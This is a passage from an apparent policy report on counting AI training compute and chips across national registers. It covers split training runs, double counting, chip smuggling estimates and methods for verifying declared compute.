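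Decentralised runs are still small. The largest at the end of 2025 had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time. But their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If they kept growing that fast, the largest would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by about the end of 2026, and 10^26 FLOP during 2027.

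Epoch doubts that decentralised projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, because they would have to assemble a very large number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulated proteins, reached a peak speed that would deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would be enough to require notification to the EU, but far too little to compete with the largest laboratories.

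### One run in four countries

Suppose a developer based in country A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It performs 5 × 10^25 on its own chips in A, 4 × 10^25 in B and 3 × 10^25 in C. A provider based in D owns the chips in B and C and rents them to the developer. All four countries want to record runs above 10^26 FLOP. For the market rule, assume the developer sells the model only in B and D.

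The table gives each country's figure in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum | Countries above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by location | 5 | 4 | 3 | – | 12 | None |
| All by owner | 5 | – | – | 7 | 12 | None |
| All by developer | 12 | – | – | – | 12 | A |
| All by market | – | 12 | – | 12 | 24 | B and D |
| A by developer, B and C by location, D by owner | 12 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 26 | A |
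| Only A keeps a register, by location | 5 | no register | no register | no register | 5 | None |

If all four countries use the location rule or all use the owner rule, the figures add up correctly, but each government could truthfully report that it had no run above the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover every part of the run, but under the location rule, the one large run would then be recorded as three medium-sized ones.

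Under the developer rule, A records the right figure and no other country has an entry. Under the market rule, B and D each record the right figure for the model, but adding their registers together would count the same compute twice. If the developer also started selling in C, the sum would rise to 3.6 × 10^26 operations, even though no more compute had been used.

The mixed case is the most realistic, because each government has chosen a sensible rule for its own purposes. A wants to supervise its developers, B and C want to know what happens in their data centres, and D wants to supervise its cloud company. The national figures add up to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the true total, because the 7 × 10^25 FLOP performed on rented chips is counted three times, once by A, once by B and C together, and once by D.

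The error disappears if each country publishes only the runs above 10^26, because only A's entry exceeds that threshold. But it can return for larger runs. If the run were ten times as large and divided in the same proportions, A would record 1.2 × 10^27, B 4 × 10^26, C 3 × 10^26 and D 7 × 10^26. All four entries would exceed the threshold, and their sum would again be more than double the true total.

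If only A keeps a register and it uses the location rule, the register shows 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than half the run, so A's officials would conclude that their own company was well below the threshold. If A used the developer rule instead, it would have the right figure. A country can therefore supervise its own developers without foreign registers if it uses the developer rule, although A would still need B, C or D to confirm what the developer reported.

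### Whether split runs are manageable

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about split runs are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute for the largest models, even if they spread it over many sites, so a government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Providers know who rents large amounts of compute, and if they shared this information through a government programme, a customer renting from several of them would stand out. Building enough data centres in secret would also be hard, because even the smaller ones would be large and the fibre connecting them would require major construction.

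Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect split runs to make large training efforts harder to detect and stop, but they still consider export controls effective. A limit on how many chips a country can buy applies however the buyers arrange the chips.

Others think that splitting undermines compute thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from 2024, argued that a threshold for customers of a single data centre would show developers exactly how much compute to use at each one, but its author didn't know at the time whether a run could span data centres owned by different companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption that the largest runs take place in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and warns that, within a decade, governments could lose the ability to detect such runs physically. It also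 takes seriously an argument by the scholar Mueller that compute for AI is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling nearly all computers.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that developers could carry out training runs above current thresholds at sites too small to require registration under existing proposals. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size at which sites would have to register, but notes that this would make tracking compute harder and more intrusive.

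These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Heim and Pilz are talking about companies, while the critics' strongest evidence concerns sites. If a register records a developer's total compute for a model, splitting the run among twelve buildings doesn't change the entry, but a register that lists only sites above a certain size can miss the run entirely. The critics' evidence is therefore strong against a threshold for individual sites and much weaker against one for a developer's total.

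The optimistic view relies on providers sharing data, and they aren't all in one country. A US government programme could combine the records of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but probably not those of Chinese cloud companies or providers owned by other states. In the example, D's government could find 7 × 10^25 FLOP in its provider's records, but would learn of the other 5 × 10^25 only from A or the developer.

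Reinforcement learning could also weaken the argument about visible construction. It needs less communication between chips than the main training phase, so it may be easier to spread over distant sites without special fibre. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect was highly uncertain. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralised project, more than 800 computers generated attempts at problems, which other machines used to refine a 32-billion-parameter model. The Commission's definition would count the computing behind those attempts as training compute, but a provider hosting the computers might record it as inference. A location-based register would therefore need the developer to report which rented computers it used for the run.

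### One identifier and one lead register

Governments could avoid most of these problems without agreeing on a single attribution rule if they gave each run one identifier and one lead register. Only the lead register's entry would count towards a world total. Other countries could keep any local records they needed, as long as they used the same identifier.

Under a similar arrangement in EU data protection law, a company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, usually in the country of its main establishment, while the other states' authorities remain involved.

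The lead register for a training run should normally be in the developer's home country, because only the developer knows how much compute the whole run used. Governments would have to define the home country in advance, for example as the country where the developer's ultimate parent company is based when the run starts. Without a fixed date, the sale of a developer to a foreign company could move years of entries from one country's total to another's.

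In the example, the developer would register the planned run in A before training began and receive an identifier. It would give the identifier to the provider when it rented the chips, and the provider would include it in its reports to B, C and D. The registers would then contain:

| Register | Role | FLOP recorded | FLOP added to the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lead | 1.2 × 10^26, of which 5 × 10^25 in A, 4 × 10^25 in B and 3 × 10^25 in C | 1.2 × 10^26 |
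| B | Local record | 4 × 10^25 | 0 |
| C | Local record | 3 × 10^25 | 0 |
| D | Provider's record | 7 × 10^25 | 0 |

The local records also help officials check the lead entry. The figures from B and C should add up to D's, and that total should match the rented part of A's. If D's provider reported 9 × 10^25, officials would know which run to ask about, but they wouldn't if the four numbers were unlabelled.

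Partners in a joint project would choose one lead register and record their shares there. The company that organises a decentralised run, such as Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-2, could register it in the company's home country, so that hundreds of contributors wouldn't each have to register. If a project had no organiser, governments would need another rule, perhaps based on who publishes the model.

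The scheme does little about a developer that never asks for an identifier. Providers could refuse to rent large clusters to developers without an identifier, but developers with their own chips don't need a provider.

This arrangement can start with a few countries. If C keeps no register, A's entry still gives the full 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and D's records still cover the work done in C. If A keeps no register, D would be the best substitute for A as lead register, and could require the provider to get the full total from the developer before renting out the chips. Without that requirement, D would record only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and no register would count the work done on the developer's own chips in A.

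## Adding national registers together

Even if every run has an identifier and a lead register, someone still has to combine the registers. When a company prepares accounts for a group of subsidiaries, it adds up their figures and cancels sales between them, which would otherwise inflate the group's revenue. A world total of compute needs similar adjustments for chips that have crossed a border and models built from other models.

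### From separate files to one total

The compiler first needs every register to describe its entries in the same terms. If countries submit raw chip counts and itemised FLOP instead of converted totals, the compiler can convert every entry with the same table.

National registers need the same closing date and a rule for chips in transit before they can be added together. If 50,000 chips leave one country on 28 December and reach another on 10 January, two registers that close on 31 December may both omit them. The simplest remedy is for the sending country to keep counting the chips until the receiving country confirms their arrival.

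The next step is to match entries by identifier. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a server rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, said it had traced the numbers to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Gigabyte had shipped the rack legally as a sample, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai. Tracing it to the customer required both the Chinese documents and the Taiwanese sales records.

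If the same chip appears in two registers, its owner has probably sold it abroad and the seller's country hasn't deleted its entry, so the total should count only the later entry. If one country has deleted a chip as exported and no other country has added it, the chip belongs on a list of missing chips.

Duplicates are harder to spot without identifiers. In its estimate of who owns the world's chips, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not properly subtracted them from the category "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, until Epoch corrected it in April 2026.

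The compiler can settle some differences by rule. If a lead register gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a run and the compute providers' records add up to 7 × 10^25, the difference is within the 30% margin that the EU permits, so the compiler can keep the lead figure and note the other. Chip counts allow no such margin, because chips are whole objects. If one country records sending 10,000 chips and the other records receiving 9,600, somebody has to find out what happened to the other 400.

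The published total should come with an estimate of its error, which depends on whether the registers share the same errors. Suppose twenty countries each report 1 million H100-equivalents, and each figure is typically 10% too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total of 20 million is typically wrong by about 450,000, or 2.2%. If all twenty used a conversion table that overstated compute by 10%, the total would be wrong by about 2 million, and comparing the registers would not reveal the error. Run registers may also be biased downward, because developers near a threshold have a reason to choose the lowest estimate the rules allow.

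### Models built from other models

Adding up the training compute of different models can give a badly wrong total even when every entry is correct. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes its parameters, and ten companies each fine-tune it with 10^23 FLOP. If each company reports cumulative compute, which includes the compute used to train the base model, each reports 4.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ten entries add up to 4.01 × 10^26. But the chips performed only 4.1 × 10^25 operations, 4 × 10^25 for the base model and 10^24 for the ten fine-tuning runs together, so the sum is nearly ten times too high.

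To avoid counting a base model's compute more than once, each entry should add only its own new operations to the world total and name the models it builds on. A regulator that needs a model's cumulative compute, perhaps to compare it with a threshold, can add the model's new operations to those of every model it descends from.

The EU's one-third rule would keep these ten companies out of its record, because each used far less than a third of the base model's compute. Companies that made larger changes would enter the record, and the overcount would be smaller.

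| | Ten small alterations | Ten large alterations |
|---|---|---|
| New compute for each altered model | 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cumulative compute for each | 4.01 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Sum of the ten cumulative figures | 4.01 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| Operations the chips performed, including the base | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Sum divided by operations performed | 9.8 | 2.9 |

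Double counting can also occur when models are merged. If another developer merges two of the lightly altered models, adding their cumulative figures gives 8.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts their shared base model twice. The correct figure is 4.02 × 10^25. Calculating it requires listing each ancestor only once, which is how Erben and colleagues would treat merged models.

The rule fails when the base model has no entry, perhaps because its developer is in a country without a register. The ten small alterations would then add 10^24 FLOP to the total, but the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the base model would be left out. The first register to receive an altered version could create a placeholder entry for the base model, with an estimate of its compute. Every other register would have to use the same placeholder, because if ten countries each created their own, the total would again include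 the base model ten times.

Compute used to generate training data can also be counted more than once when the data is sold. Suppose a company uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to generate text and sells it to ten developers. Under a definition that counts private synthetic data, each developer would include the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in its own total, if it knew the figure. The data would need its own entry and identifier so that the world total could include that compute only once.

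### The chip balance

Chips last for years and move between countries, so a chip register can use a check that a run register can't. For any country and year,

opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips retired = closing stock

In a hypothetical example, countries P, Q and R trade only with one another. P makes most of the chips, Q is a trading hub, and R makes a few chips and buys many more. During the year P sends 150,000 H100-equivalents to Q and 100,000 to R, and Q sends 60,000 to R. R records the shipment from Q as an import, but Q doesn't record it as an export.

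| | P | Q | R | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Made | 400 | – | 50 | 450 |
| Imported | – | 150 | 160 | 310 |
| Exported | 250 | – | – | 250 |
| Retired | 20 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| Closing stock on the books | 630 | 245 | 400 | 1,275 |
| Chips present | 630 | 185 | 400 | 1,215 |

Each country's column adds up, so officials in Q and R have no reason to suspect a mistake. The mistake is visible only in the last column, where total imports exceed total exports by 60,000. The two should be equal, because every import in this example is another country's export. Recording the shipment in other ways would have different effects.

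| Who records the shipment from Q to R | Q's closing stock | R's closing stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 185 | 400 | 1,215, which is correct |
| Only R | 245 | 400 | 1,275, which is 60 too high |
| Only Q | 185 | 340 | 1,155, which is 60 too low |
| Neither | 245 | 340 | 1,215, which is correct, but the figures for Q and R are wrong |

If neither country records the shipment, comparing their records doesn't help, because imports and exports match. Somebody has to count the chips in Q.

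A similar count exists for one company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 AI chips since 2023. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, since some chips may have been in storage or in transit to a data centre. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Straits Times reported that the US government blacklisted the company in November 2026 over the risk that its chips would reach unauthorised users.

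### What China and Malaysia recorded

Trade between Malaysia and China resembles the case in which only the receiving country records the shipment. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion difference between these records, which statisticians call mirror data, consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion worth of chips.

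Neither record looks strange by itself, but a reader who had only Malaysia's would put the server trade at about a sixth of what China recorded. The direction of the gap also fits smuggling. Selling chips under US export control is not illegal in China, so a buyer there has less reason to hide a server from customs than the seller who needs to get it out of Malaysia.

A chip balance counts chips, but customs records often give only a value. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per chip, $3.2 billion would be about 100,000 chips or 180,000 H100-equivalents. The number would be lower if the trade included ordinary servers, or if importers declared the black-market price, which can be twice as high. Some of these chips may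 also be ones that Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

Two countries' records can also differ when both are accurate. Under international guidance on trade statistics, countries should record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. This creates a gap without any smuggling, and could explain part of the $3.2 billion. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but that normally adds a few per cent and could not turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.

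Goods that only pass through a country can also make countries' trade records disagree, because national trade statistics usually leave them out. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, in transit between two Asian countries. The shipper had declared them as ordinary electronics. If they had got through, the destination country might have recorded an import from Malaysia with no matching Malaysian export.

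Some chips cross several borders before anyone uses them. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that a chip may make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a customer. These trips cause no counting errors if both countries record them in both directions, but if a return trip goes unrecorded, the chip stays on the wrong country's register. The article also reports that some chip shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance.

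Customs categories are too broad for counting AI chips. Heading 8471 covers every kind of computer from cheap laptops to Nvidia's AI servers, and Taiwan's trade agency publishes export data only at that level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Chips shipped separately may come under a heading for computer parts. Even records of single shipments can lack detail. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that the records analysts used to follow a Chinese reseller's sales to Russia omitted the processors' manufacturer.

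C4ADS (2026), a research organisation funded mostly by the US government, counted only shipments whose records named the chips. For 2022 to 2025, it found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that had passed through Southeast Asia and India in a suspicious pattern. That is about 0.4% of the gap between Malaysia's figures and China's. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low.

Two records can also agree and both be wrong. In 2025 Singapore's police investigated a shipment of servers to Malaysia and arrested several people accused of misleading the suppliers about who would use the servers, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Singapore and Malaysia could have recorded the same number of servers on the same day and still listed the wrong owner.

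### Smuggled chips in a national and a world total

Epoch AI's wider estimate, which doesn't depend on trade data, puts the compute smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. It excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the number at both ends and combined the results.

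At the supply end, indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, nine tenths of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, partly because that is the estimated detection rate for tax evasion, but gave a range of 10% to 80%. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. With all the adjustments, Epoch's estimate is 530,000.

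At the other end, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and arrived at 700,000. Averaging the two estimates gave a narrower range than either had alone. That range may be somewhat too narrow, because the evidence for both estimates probably includes some of the same chips.

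CNAS (2025), a think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, most likely about 140,000. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are broadly consistent, but they share weak points because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the vendor calculation from CNAS.

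Smuggling changes China's total far more than the world's. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or domestic production. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises that to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. China's share of a world total of 20 million would then be about 9% instead of 6%, and could be between 7% and 14%.

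A world total based on sales includes the smuggled chips, because the manufacturers sold them before anyone smuggled them, but a total based on national registers might not. If the chips stay on the registers of the countries they left, the world total is right but several national totals are wrong. If those countries notice the chips are missing and delete them, and China doesn't add them, the world total is 660,000 chips too low, or about 3%. If China registers them before the other countries delete them, the world total is about 3% too high.

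An error of 3% hardly matters for the world's growth rate, but it matters more for a limit on training. At 40% of their rated speed, 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete nearly two runs of 10^27 FLOP in twelve weeks. Someone would first have to gather the chips in one place, and much of the reported trade is in small lots. One vendor told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

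### How states account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked national accounts of nuclear material for decades. Its model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the 1972 document INFCIRC/153, requires each state to keep its own accounting system and report to the agency. The state divides its nuclear sites into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, the operator measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is called "material unaccounted for". A physical count would also make a chip balance much more useful, because it can reveal a shipment that neither the exporting nor the importing country recorded.

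Under the agreement, the exporting state also stays responsible for a shipment until the importing state takes over, no later than when the material reaches its destination. Both states report the transfer, and the IAEA compares the reports. Under the same rule, Q would have remained responsible for the chips it sent to R until R confirmed their arrival, and that confirmation would have prompted a question to Q.

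Chips should be easier to account for than much nuclear material. A plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel handles it as liquid and powder and can't measure it exactly. If the plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, 80 kilograms could be missing or just mismeasured. The IAEA regards 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Chips with serial numbers are more like sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count one by one.

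The International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts of nuclear material don't produce a world total. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the US, Russia and China, accept safeguards only on civilian material and sites that they choose to offer, so the largest military stocks are left out. A compute register that left out the largest holders in the same way would omit most of the world's chips.

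### How the Kyoto Protocol linked carbon registries

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries and let them trade emission rights in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Each country kept its units in a national registry, and the UN climate secretariat ran the international transaction log, a central computer system that connected the registries.

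Under the rules the parties adopted in 2005, every unit had its own serial number and could be in only one account in one registry at a time. When a registry proposed a transfer, the Kyoto log automatically checked, among other things, whether a country had already cancelled the unit and whether it appeared in a second registry. If the log found a discrepancy, the registry that started the transfer had to stop it. The log could therefore catch a double entry before it happened, whereas the IAEA compares reports after material has moved.

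A similar log for chips would have rejected R's import from Q until Q recorded the export. Countries could also keep their own registers and software, provided that their messages had the same format. But a carbon unit exists only as an entry in a registry, so moving the entry moves the unit, whereas a smuggler can fly a chip out of Malaysia and leave its entry there. The log could keep records of honest trade consistent, but it would not prevent smuggling unless owners needed the entry for something, as they might when borrowing money. The rack in Shanghai could be traced partly because financing documents linked it to the data centre.

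### Compute leaves no stock to count

Neither system has an exact equivalent of a training run. Reactors leave spent fuel, which inspectors can measure. Under Kyoto, countries reported emissions in yearly national inventories outside the log, and scientists can still measure the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air. When a chip performs an operation, nothing accumulates that anyone could measure later. The finished model remains, but its parameters don't contain a count of the text it was trained on. Unused chip hours can't be saved either, so a register can't carry unused compute over to the next year.

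A run register therefore has no remaining stock to count and check against its records. The nearest substitute is an upper limit, based on the chip register, on how much compute the runs could have used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a version of this "compute accounting", in which a data centre would record what its chips did and then demonstrate that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run.

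The same calculation is possible for a whole country, but the result is rough. In a year at 40% of rated speed, 500,000 H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the country's companies have declared 5.7 × 10^27 for training and serving customers, 5 × 10^26 is left, too little for a hidden run of 10^27. But if the chips ran at 50%, they could have performed 7.8 × 10^27, and the remaining 2.1 × 10^27 would be enough for two such runs. The conclusion depends on the utilisation rate, which officials would have to learn from the companies.

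### When one country stays out

A country that keeps no register adds more error to the global total than its share of the chips would suggest. Suppose the participating countries have 18 million H100-equivalents, accurate to within 2%, and outsiders estimate that the one remaining country has 2 million, a tenth of the total, though it could have anywhere from 1 million to 4 million. If that country joined and counted as carefully as the others, the total would be between 19.6 million and 20.4 million. While it stays out, the total is between 18.6 million and 22.4 million, a range nearly five times as wide.

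Estimates also agree more closely for the US than for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave the US about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China 15%, while Epoch AI's customs data give the US 72% and China about 10%. The two sources cover different things and different periods, but their US figures differ by only a few per cent, while one Chinese figure is 50% larger than the other. The problem is worse for forecasts. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because there was too little information about Chinese projects.

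Other countries' records can narrow the range. If P and R keep registers and Q doesn't, they can add up what P sold to Q and subtract what R bought from Q. For the year in the table, Q's net gain comes to 90,000 H100-equivalents, before any scrapping. The method misses chips that Q makes itself, and it fails if Q trades with another country that has no register, because neither country would record the trade.

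A trading hub that stays out of a global register leaves a gap in the total larger than its own stock, because chips also pass through it on the way to other countries. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, called Malaysia a key node in the AI chip supply chain but noted that nobody knew where the imported chips finally went. Malaysia's government doesn't know either, and in November 2026 its trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. The Rakyat Post reported that the country had no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, although customs officers have seized AI servers that lacked an export permit. If Malaysia joined a global register, it would need Nvidia's sales records to make its first entries.

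## Checking declared figures and finding undeclared compute

So far, regulators have mostly accepted companies' compute figures on trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute in April 2026.

Checking a register means testing whether the declared numbers are right and finding out whether anything is missing. These two tasks need different evidence. A developer can report one run accurately and leave out another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, divides the second task into finding undeclared work on declared chips and finding undeclared chips.

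### Testing a declared number

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and declares a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The easiest check is to compare an estimate of the compute based on the chips with one based on the model, provided that the developer didn't derive one from the other. Such estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

A larger difference can arise without any misreporting. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, because the first excludes the repeated calculations and the second includes them. But the gap is wider than the EU's 30% margin, so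 a register has to specify which figure developers should declare.

The compute provider's bill is a better source for chip time, since the provider's income depends on it. In the example, the bill should show about 43 million chip-hours. Converting that to FLOP still requires the utilisation rate. At the usual 20% to 60%, the run used between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with the declared 6 × 10^25 but also with 4 or 9 × 10^25. If the developer had declared 2 × 10^25, the chips would have worked at only 13% of their rated speed, and the regulator would have good reason to ask why. Developers that train on their own chips have no outside bill to compare with their declared figures.

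Electricity meters provide a check that is independent of the developer's and the provider's records. By the MIRI report's figures, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so the 20,000 chips should draw 26 megawatts and use about 56 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, not counting cooling. If the meter shows half that, either many of the chips were idle or the declared chip-hours are wrong.

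Energy use is a poor guide to FLOP unless the chips on the site are already known. The work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so mistaking one generation for another released two years later would put the estimate off by a factor of about 2.6. FLOP is even harder to estimate from energy use at sites that mix AI chips with ordinary computers.

These checks could expose a declared figure that is wrong by a factor of three. That would be accurate enough for estimating a world total, but not for determining whether a developer that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP has stayed below the EU's threshold.

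### Records that an inspector can re-run

Data centre operators could also keep records of what their chips did. A low-detail record lists a few facts about each job, such as its model, its size and whether it was training or inference. An inspector can compare the entries with power readings and bills, but the record does not prove that two entries belong to separate runs. The MIRI report concludes that such a record "does not provide strong guarantees".

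A full training record, or training transcript, contains everything needed to repeat the run: the data, the settings, the random numbers that started it and copies of the parameters saved along the way. An inspector picks a segment at random, loads the saved copy from its beginning, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match closely, the segment probably ran as declared. The record also contains the model's design and the number of tokens, so the inspector can calculate the FLOP directly.

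The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and the developer has misreported 100 of them. If the inspector re-runs 20 at random and can recognise every false one, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. Re-running 50 raises the chance to over 99%. But if only 10 segments are false, 20 re-runs would find at least one only 18% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a largely invented record than a small misstatement. Re-running 20 segments of the example run would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or five weeks on 1,000 H100s.

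Researchers do not yet know whether an inspector can recognise every false segment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes existing methods as rules of thumb without a proof of security, and none works at the scale of the largest runs without heavy overhead. The MIRI report estimates that operators could start keeping full records within a year, but that methods for re-running the recorded computation would take one to five years to develop. The report gives these estimates with low confidence, and they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

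### A data centre that both sides control

A full training record contains the developer's code and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets, and no company would willingly send them to a rival government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the inspecting and inspected states would build, guard and monitor together. Normally, nothing could enter or leave without both states' agreement.

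Under the scheme, equipment in the developer's own data centre first produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data. This short string fixes the data without revealing them, so nobody can substitute a different version later. The developer then brings the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where computers check that the data match the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the result. For a compute register, the result could be just "yes" or "no" on whether the declared FLOP are within 30% of the recalculated figure.

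Harack and colleagues think states could start building such a centre immediately. The main obstacle is keeping the data safe from a determined government, a problem with no publicly known solution. They call the centre's feasibility a major crux for the whole field, since several of their proposals depend on it. They think states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

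### Accounting for the remaining chip-hours

Re-running a declared run from its record shows that the run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To show that, the operator has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. A site with 20,000 H100s has 175 million chip-hours in a year, so an inspector can rule out an undeclared run of that size there by verifying how 105 million of those hours, or 60%, were used. If the chips could reach 60% of rated speed, the inspector would have to verify 73%. If a country has ten such sites that could work together on one run, the required share rises to 96% even at the lower speed. Compute accounting therefore becomes harder as a country's stock of chips grows.

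For many chip-hours, inspectors can rule out a large training run without knowing exactly what the chips did. The most promising method in the MIRI report is to keep fast links within groups of about 128 chips and allow only slow links to everything else. The slow links are enough to answer users' questions in text but not for the constant exchange of updates in ordinary large training runs. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code, and the report estimates that states could do this within a year. But the limits would hinder some legitimate work, such as serving models that produce video, and they would be weaker evidence if developers learned to train with less communication.

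Software can also try to recognise training from signals such as power draw and network traffic. In one test on data from a cooperative computing centre, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms when training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were training, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49.

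Classification results could improve if the operator let inspectors see the code while its usual jobs were running. Inspectors would record the power pattern of each approved job and return only if later readings differed. Researchers have not yet systematically tested how well any classifier works when an operator tries to mislead it.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

An undeclared cluster needs chips, money, a building, electricity and staff, each of which can leave evidence. The amount of evidence depends on the size of the run. The table uses 2024 H100 prices and the same power figure as before, for a cluster that completes its run in twelve weeks.

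| Size of run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Electricity, without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,400 | $85 million to $110 million | 4.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34,000 | $850 million to $1.1 billion | 44 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 340,000 | $8.5 billion to $11 billion | 440 megawatts |

The largest cluster in the table would be hard to miss. In 2023 researchers estimated that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, so even the middle cluster would be on a fairly short list. The smallest cluster would be one of thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of data centres that use more than a megawatt. Newer chips need less electricity for the same run. With chips 2.6 times as efficient, the 10^27 FLOP run would need about 170 megawatts.

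Satellite images can reveal construction, and infrared images can show a building that stays at about the same temperature day and night, as busy data centres do. Neither is enough to reliably tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and some factories look similar from above. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Electricity records have a similar weakness, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often an inspector relying on them would mistake other computing for AI training.

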